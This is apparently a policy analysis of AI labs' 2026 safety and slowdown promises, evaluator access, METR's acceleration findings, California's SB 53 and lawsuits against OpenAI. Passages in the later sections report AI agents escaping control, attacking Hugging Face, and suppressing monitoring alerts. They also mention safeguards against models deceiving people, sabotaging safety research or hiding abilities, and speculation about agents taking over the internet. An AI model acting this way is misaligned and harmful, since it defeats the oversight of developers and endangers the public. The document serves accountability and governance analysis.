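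Their demand specifies who must do what, by when, and who will check, which is more than most open letters do. But it sets no pace and no penalty. The labs are supposed to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable AI, yet there is no common unit for comparing the two. Larkspur's promise that its safeguards would keep pace with its models had the same problem.

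The demand also binds only those who accept it. The five did not say what they would do if the labs ignored them, although unlike most people who write open letters, they could introduce a bill. They wanted the labs to start without waiting for a law because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Three days later OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, who had also signed the July letter. In it, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training models with more computing power. He added that he expected and hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the labs had shared safety standards. This was a forecast and a hope for the whole industry, and he didn't say that OpenAI would slow down first.

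He came closer to a promise when he wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The word "unilaterally" adds some substance because it means OpenAI would not wait for other developers, whereas in June Anthropic had expected to slow down only if others did. But "as needed" lets OpenAI decide when that is. Governments at Bletchley kept similar discretion when they promised to act "as appropriate".

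Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI also has reasons to move quickly. He said the company directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that greatly speeding up research is the right choice for researchers collectively. The best argument he knows for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he warned against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness". According to Fortune, OpenAI reported the same day that its researchers had each run more experiments in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025.

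Amodei (2026) followed on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The other was the July break-in, which convinced him that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. In his view, a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from, but an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the danger.

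Some signatories of the July letter had understood "pace" as a possible ban and others as progress faster than today's. Amodei partly clarified the term. He meant that companies take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it, but he did not define "adequate". Under his definition, training continues and progress "will still seem fast".

Altman replied within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from public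 release.

### Grading the plan and the replies

Amodei's plan has three steps, and only the first is a promise by his own company. The six-part checklist separates them clearly.

| Statement | Who acts? | What do they do? | When? | By what measure? | Who checks? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Give outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" | "Now" | Comparison with its own risk teams | The evaluators | No answer |
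| Step 2: coordination among democracies | Labs, with government support | Agree on safety standards and limits on "unchecked" progress | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Step 3: global coordination | Democratic governments | "Attempt to coordinate" with authoritarian ones | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Altman's reply | OpenAI | Give evaluators the same kind of access | No answer | Anthropic's, by implication | The evaluators | No answer |
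| Musk's reply | Nobody | Nothing | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. Anthropic promised these evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". Anyone who knows what those teams can see can tell whether the evaluators have about the same access, and the evaluators can complain publicly if their access falls short.

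The first step is useful because it provides someone to check other promises, but it doesn't slow anything down itself. Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains models as well as the finished products. If Larkspur promised to withhold a model that helped more than five of 50 volunteers, an embedded evaluator could see whether it had counted honestly. But the evaluator could only report how fast Larkspur was developing AI unless the company had also made a promise about its pace.

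The second and third steps depend on competitors and governments, so it would be unfair to treat them as Anthropic's broken promises if they don't happen. But the three steps don't cover what Anthropic would do about its own pace in the meantime, which is a fair question. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several versions of the third step. The easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, and the hardest would put a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this to treaties that capped the number of missiles. Missiles are easy to count, but a change from what he called "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would be harder to measure.

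Altman's reply is a commitment, and readers have a fair idea of what he promised because he adopted a promise that Anthropic had already described. ABC News reported that he called the evaluators a "great idea", but he did not name an evaluator or specify a month.

Musk's three words didn't commit him to anything, but they passed the reversal test, since President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both disagreed with Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly notes that neither rival had endorsed Amodei's full plan. Musk later suggested holding back releases, but this also misses half of the problem. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the company can still use the model to build the next one, which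 is what worried Amodei.

### Who got inside, and when

Anthropic kept its promise in 33 days. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It had grouped its outside evaluators into three tiers.

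| Tier | Evaluators named | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | METR | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

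The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with other companies, although it says it will generally try to share it when there is good reason. METR also prevents its researchers on other Anthropic projects from seeing the six evaluators' work. Outside the excluded categories, Anthropic's staff may tell the six what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

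Reviewers' right to publish matters most to outsiders, but the September promise of "employee-like access" had not settled it, because an ordinary employee can read a great deal and publish none of it. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, a source told Reuters. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

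Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is helpful but, as Anthropic admits, imperfect. Regulators choose a bank's examiners and can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR, whose strongest sanction is bad publicity. METR has some financial independence because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though NDTV reported that it accepts free use of the companies' models.

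OpenAI's promise is harder to track. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes one piece of work inside OpenAI published after Altman's reply. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing a safety system there, and METR published the results on October 22. They examined the system as it was on July 21, seven weeks before Altman's reply, so the project may not be a result of his promise. Their access was also limited to three weeks rather than ongoing. Altman set no date, so OpenAI can say that it isn't late.

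### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from talking with staff, and in October a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what staff may tell them. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

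The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

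Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't judge the accounts without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed.

The dismissals make OpenAI's promise harder to keep, whichever account of them is right. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed will probably tell an evaluator less, even one with a badge and a laptop. Five days after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish their assessments promptly and disclose limits on their access. OpenAI could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing a rule like Anthropic's, which lists what staff must not share with evaluators and lets them discuss the rest.

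### An accord with auditors and no speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came closest to Amodei's second step. Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page document on September 29: Musk, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Huang. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

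The companies promised four layers of oversight: technical controls on their models, an internal team that tests the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes their statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

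The accord therefore specifies who must act, what they must do and who will check. It has no deadline and no penalty, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The third layer requires much less than an embedded evaluator, since an auditor who visited for a week each year would satisfy it. But the accord bound Musk and Zuckerberg to more than they had promised before. Someone could now ask xAI who its outside auditor is, whereas Musk's statement that "Dario is right" didn't commit him to any action.

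The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may improve a model. Huang could therefore oppose Amodei's slowdown and still sign it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's best-known publication from inside a lab that autumn was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on November 5. It came from a project separate from the work of the six embedded evaluators. The project began on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, and ended on October 29. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

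METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks has doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. On the index of benchmark scores that Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

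METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them 12 times as productive, because the employees had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

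The estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But AI may soon take over more kinds of research and speed up progress further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it is hard to argue that they found it because they expected to.

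Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they must take on trust, which is better than a silent omission but much less informative than seeing the data.

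McCandlish's worry that the details would help other developers go faster is serious in a debate about slowing down, but withholding them also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. The embedded team works under stricter terms, because Anthropic can redact only the categories it fixed in advance. If one of those categories is broad enough to cover anything that might help a competitor, Anthropic could still withhold much the same information.

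### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a second document, which shows more clearly what an outside evaluator can do. It reviews part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August, and METR was able to read both the public and private versions of the report.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about the speed-up from AI. The public version reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private numbers that research was going 1.97 times as fast on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

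Anthropic's best guess supported the public sentence, which was not a lie. But a reader could not have told from "not yet" that the company was so close to the line or so unsure whether it had crossed it. This mattered because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

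Readers of the public report could not have caught this with the checklist, because catching it required seeing both versions. After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected.

### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI has the best claim to have paced its development, because it paused training and testing in September. The pause fits Pachocki's vague promise that OpenAI would withhold scaling when needed, and OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on it. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month and had a successor by November. A pause shows that a lab can stop for a while, but the lab's average pace also depends on how fast it goes before and after.

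Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and it didn't announce a pause. The Indian Express reported that one of the unreleased models METR examined finished training in September or October, so Anthropic was completing new models around the time its chief executive called for a slower pace.

METR's assessment can't show that Anthropic sped up after promising to slow down, because it covers about a year of progress, less than seven weeks of which came after Amodei's essay. A company also can't reverse in October the effects of decisions it made in June. If Anthropic has slowed down, the next measurement should be lower.

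That measurement would mean more if Anthropic had set itself a target. It could promise, for instance, to keep its progress over any 12 months below 1.5 times the 2024–25 rate, and let the embedded evaluators calculate the figure. METR's work suggests that this is possible but would be hard to enforce. With a range of 1.3 to 3 times, even a company that was really progressing twice as fast could claim to be within the limit. A first target might have to be looser, or cover something easier to measure, such as the computing power used for automated research.

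The assessment is also relevant to Musk's idea of slowing releases while research continues. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. If labs held back more models, the public would see slower progress while the labs continued at the same speed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) counted the embedded evaluators as a promise kept. He thinks legislation should include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily, "which we hope to formalize over time". The legislators in New York, Illinois and California had told the labs two months earlier to negotiate a pace immediately, but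 he still described a joint limit as something for a future law.

He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This large promise depends on a belief that only Anthropic can report.

### Four reasons for waiting

The people involved gave four reasons why slowing down is difficult: antitrust law, competition, China and President Trump. Each of these obstacles can prevent only some actions.

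Antitrust law is an obstacle to the kind of framework the legislators wanted. American law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they supply, and a deal among five labs to improve their products more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. But the law doesn't forbid one company from slowing down alone, and it didn't stop six executives from promising at the White House to set safety standards together. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. Labs that see antitrust law as their main obstacle could submit a draft pacing agreement and publish the department's answer.

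Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, ABC News reported. Addressing AI safety covers much more than slowing down, so his remark doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI could slow down without either. Still, the remark makes it hard for OpenAI to blame the law for a delay in admitting evaluators.

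Trump's opposition works in a similar way. Without his support, Congress is unlikely to pass a speed limit or an antitrust exemption, and the international part of Amodei's plan needs the American government. Trump told the audience at the signing, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Yet he signed on to outside audits 17 days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, and his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. That policy did not require any lab to train its next model on schedule. The Associated Press noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked.

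Competition with China is a good reason to doubt that American labs would stop for long, because a rival government could use the time to catch up. It is a weaker argument against slowing down slightly, which Amodei argued would give up little strategic advantage. He also wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls" that keep advanced chips from it. This position makes a global agreement harder, because China has less to gain from limiting the pace of development while it is behind and export controls are keeping it there. Competition with China is not an obstacle to embedded evaluators, because having them in a San Francisco office does not reduce the American lead.

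The remaining obstacle, competition, seems to have prevented the most. A lab that slows down alone bears the whole disadvantage, so competition can keep labs from slowing down even when no law or president forbids it. But it didn't stop OpenAI's September pause or Anthropic's decision to let six outsiders read its internal documents.

Executives also sometimes overstate what they are giving up. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that selling shares to the public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. International Business Times reported that OpenAI's finance chief had told employees the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027, so the company may not have been planning to list in 2026 anyway. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November, ten weeks after its chief executive had asked the industry to slow down.

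## How courts and regulators treat vague promises

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors gained new grounds to sue the company over its statements to them. US securities law makes a company liable for a false or misleading statement of fact if it was material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Judges often dismiss such suits because the statement was puffery, which is praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

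Courts decide whether a statement is puffery by asking whether evidence could prove it false and whether a sensible person would have acted on it. Larkspur's claim to take biological misuse "extremely seriously" would almost certainly fail both tests. The statement "Three of 50 volunteers succeeded in our latest trial" would pass both, so Larkspur could be held liable if the real number was 20.

Promises are harder to sue over than statements of fact. A broken promise is fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it, and a public promise usually isn't a contract because nobody gave anything in return. This is partly why the White House commitments of 2023 had little legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still treat a broken public promise as deceptive, as it has with specific promises in companies' privacy policies.

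### Why detail is riskier

Two decisions by the same federal appeals court show how detail can create liability. In January 2016, regulators barred the health insurer Cigna from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans after finding serious failures. Shareholders sued over Cigna's claim to have "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements" and the praise of integrity in its code of ethics. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the court held that these statements were too generic to mislead a reasonable investor, and called the code of ethics a textbook example of puffery.

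JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, had a harder case to defend than Cigna because its statements were more specific. It told investors that it had pollution-control equipment and monitoring teams on duty 24 hours a day. Shareholders sued, alleging that the equipment was already failing to stop serious pollution, which the company had not mentioned. In *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), the court let the suit go ahead because the details could have convinced investors that the measures were working.

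Regulators apply similar reasoning to claims about AI. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Delphia had told clients that it fed their data, such as spending and social media activity, into its AI to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had not used the data this way. If Delphia had only called its technology "cutting-edge", the SEC would have had much less to disprove. Delphia neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them.

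The law treats specific statements about the future more leniently. Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in 1995, partly because companies had stopped publishing forecasts for fear of lawsuits. A listed company is protected if it identifies a forecast as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. A listed company could therefore predict an automated researcher by March 2028 with little legal risk, as long as it believed the prediction.

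The safe harbor doesn't cover private companies like OpenAI or statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it wouldn't protect Anthropic's statement in its listing documents that it expected AI progress to double in speed. A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing security failures as a risk when it already knew of one in its Google+ social network. By the same reasoning, a listed lab whose agents had already escaped their test environment would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned only that they "may" do so.

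### What California now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of the labs' promises binding even if no investor loses money. It applies to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

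| Duty | Exact requirement | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A large developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and risks from internal use | It may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain what kind of material it removed |
| Follow the framework | A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" it | The developer chooses most of what it promises |
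| Keep it current | A large developer must review it yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | No outside approval |
| Report on new models | Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a model, and large ones must include their risk assessments | The same redactions |
| Tell the truth | No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages it, and large ones may not mislead anyone about following their framework | Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances |
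| Report serious incidents | Every frontier developer must tell the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only incidents that meet the law's definition |

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

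SB 53 supplies a consequence for failure, an item on the six-part checklist that nearly all the earlier promises lacked. It does less to establish who checks compliance. According to the California State Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to issue certain regulations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

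The law also doesn't require a precise framework. A company must describe how it approaches thresholds, but it can meet much of that duty with loose language. If Larkspur writes that it "will consider appropriate safeguards", SB 53 obliges it only to consider them.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets similar duties. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office to oversee them, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It deals with vagueness more directly, because companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able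 to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group tested how it applies to loosely worded promises. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that this rating required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

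OpenAI had anticipated the problem in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High cybersecurity rating required these safeguards for any internal use, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities of a model". OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when high cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability, so the safeguards weren't required.

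The dispute is therefore partly about what the rule requires and partly about what the model can do. On the first point, OpenAI conceded that readers could interpret its wording as The Midas Project did. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him at all. OpenAI's explanation of why autonomy matters is sensible, since a model that can't sustain a long plan would struggle to sabotage its developer. But OpenAI published this interpretation of the rule on the day it released the model, when it had the most to gain from it.

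On the second point, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The evidence it published is mixed:

- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for the previous Codex model, which OpenAI said suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- A US government testing center saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis.
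- Irregular, an outside security lab, gave it a separate set of attacks that required planning through many stages, and it solved none of them.

OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that rating out, but for autonomy it cited a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading.

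The system card also makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had the safeguards anyway. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but it reviewed that use only after it had happened. It acknowledged that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report for internal use would require.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the outcome of the complaint remains unclear. A court would have had to decide questions not covered in SB 53, such as whether to interpret an ambiguous framework in the company's favor. In contract disputes, judges often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for frameworks would give companies a reason to fix unclear wording before releasing a model.

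In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, critics argued about another part of the same framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the definition of "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the rating above High. The framework was at least specific enough for critics to name the threshold and ask OpenAI whether the model had crossed it.

### California v. OpenAI

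California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

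The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits "fraudulent" business practices, which in California means those likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money by believing its statements. Bonta can pursue the nuisance claim without relying on those statements, because that claim concerns whether the testing itself endangered the public.

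OpenAI could still argue that some of its assurances were puffery. Much will depend on its exact words, because phrases such as "robust monitoring" and "strict control" have no fixed meaning. If OpenAI told the public that it watched its experiments constantly, a court could test that claim more easily by comparing it with what happened. The California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

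The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also cites a vaguer statement, the "first commitment" to humanity in OpenAI's June essay. That statement would be a poor basis for a deception claim, because no log or email could prove it false.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta says the full number remains unknown because OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

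OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Pusateri also said that the company had found no other incident as severe, and listed steps it had taken since July, including publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards. These replies mostly concern OpenAI's conduct after the attack and don't establish whether its earlier assurances were accurate. Those assurances aren't made true by other labs having the same problem, though it is fair to ask why only one lab is in court.

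The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The maximum single penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times as much, but courts can count many violations when a company has misled the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

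No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side must hand over evidence before a trial. That account may be more valuable to the public than the penalties, but a settlement could prevent it.

### The founding mission in court

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI tested a much older and vaguer promise. When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in 2015, it said it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying that mission for personal gain. His main claim at trial was that they had breached a charitable trust, a legal arrangement that obliges people to use donated money for a stated purpose.

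On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI's mission bound anyone. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

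Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. California allowed three years to bring his charitable trust claim and two to bring his unjust enrichment claim, as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. Musk argued that he had grasped the extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known far earlier because he had worked so closely with the company.

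The vagueness of the mission made this argument possible. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, took billions of dollars from Microsoft and restructured in 2025, and a critic could have called any of these steps the betrayal. If OpenAI had promised to publish all its research by a certain date, it would have been clear when it broke the promise. When a mission is vague, a donor may have weak grounds for suing early but may miss the deadline for suing by waiting for stronger evidence.

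Public officials were better placed to use OpenAI's mission. However a court might have interpreted it, the mission gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, leverage to demand something specific. They agreed not to oppose OpenAI's 2025 restructuring only after it accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.

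### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

The Cigna and JinkoSolar cases suggest that a cautious lawyer will remove detail from public statements. SB 53 could have a similar effect, because a company that promises less in its framework has fewer ways to break the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed.

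Anthropic and Meta both weakened their frameworks in the months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing alone can't show that liability caused either change. Anthropic had begun to loosen its policy before the law existed, and it gave other reasons for the rewrite. A better test would be to count the checkable promises in each framework before and after January 2026, and compare the companies that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't. Nobody has made that comparison yet, so the effect of SB 53 on the wording of frameworks is unknown.

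The Codex complaint suggests a different risk, which is that companies may rate their models less cautiously if regulators punish every gap that follows a cautious rating. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model deserved it. If the company had waited for proof, critics would have had no obvious rule to cite.

Companies' candid statements can also be used against them in court. Bonta used OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. They quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes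 "really, really badly", and a 2015 remark by Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, to argue that the companies know what they are risking. If the suit succeeds, other executives may stop giving numerical estimates of the risk.

Research on company forecasts only partly supports the worry. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts in the year after Congress created the safe harbor. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. But Houston and colleagues (2019) found that companies published fewer forecasts when legal changes made such suits less likely. One explanation is that investors also sue companies for hiding bad news, so the threat of a suit can encourage a company to disclose it.

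These studies are about earnings, which are measured in dollars, so their findings may not apply to safety promises. But they suggest that the effect of liability depends on whether the law also punishes silence. SB 53 partly does, because a large developer that publishes no framework breaks the law. Vague wording is still safer for a company under SB 53, whereas signatories of the European code must give at least one measurable threshold.

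## Whether specific wording predicts action

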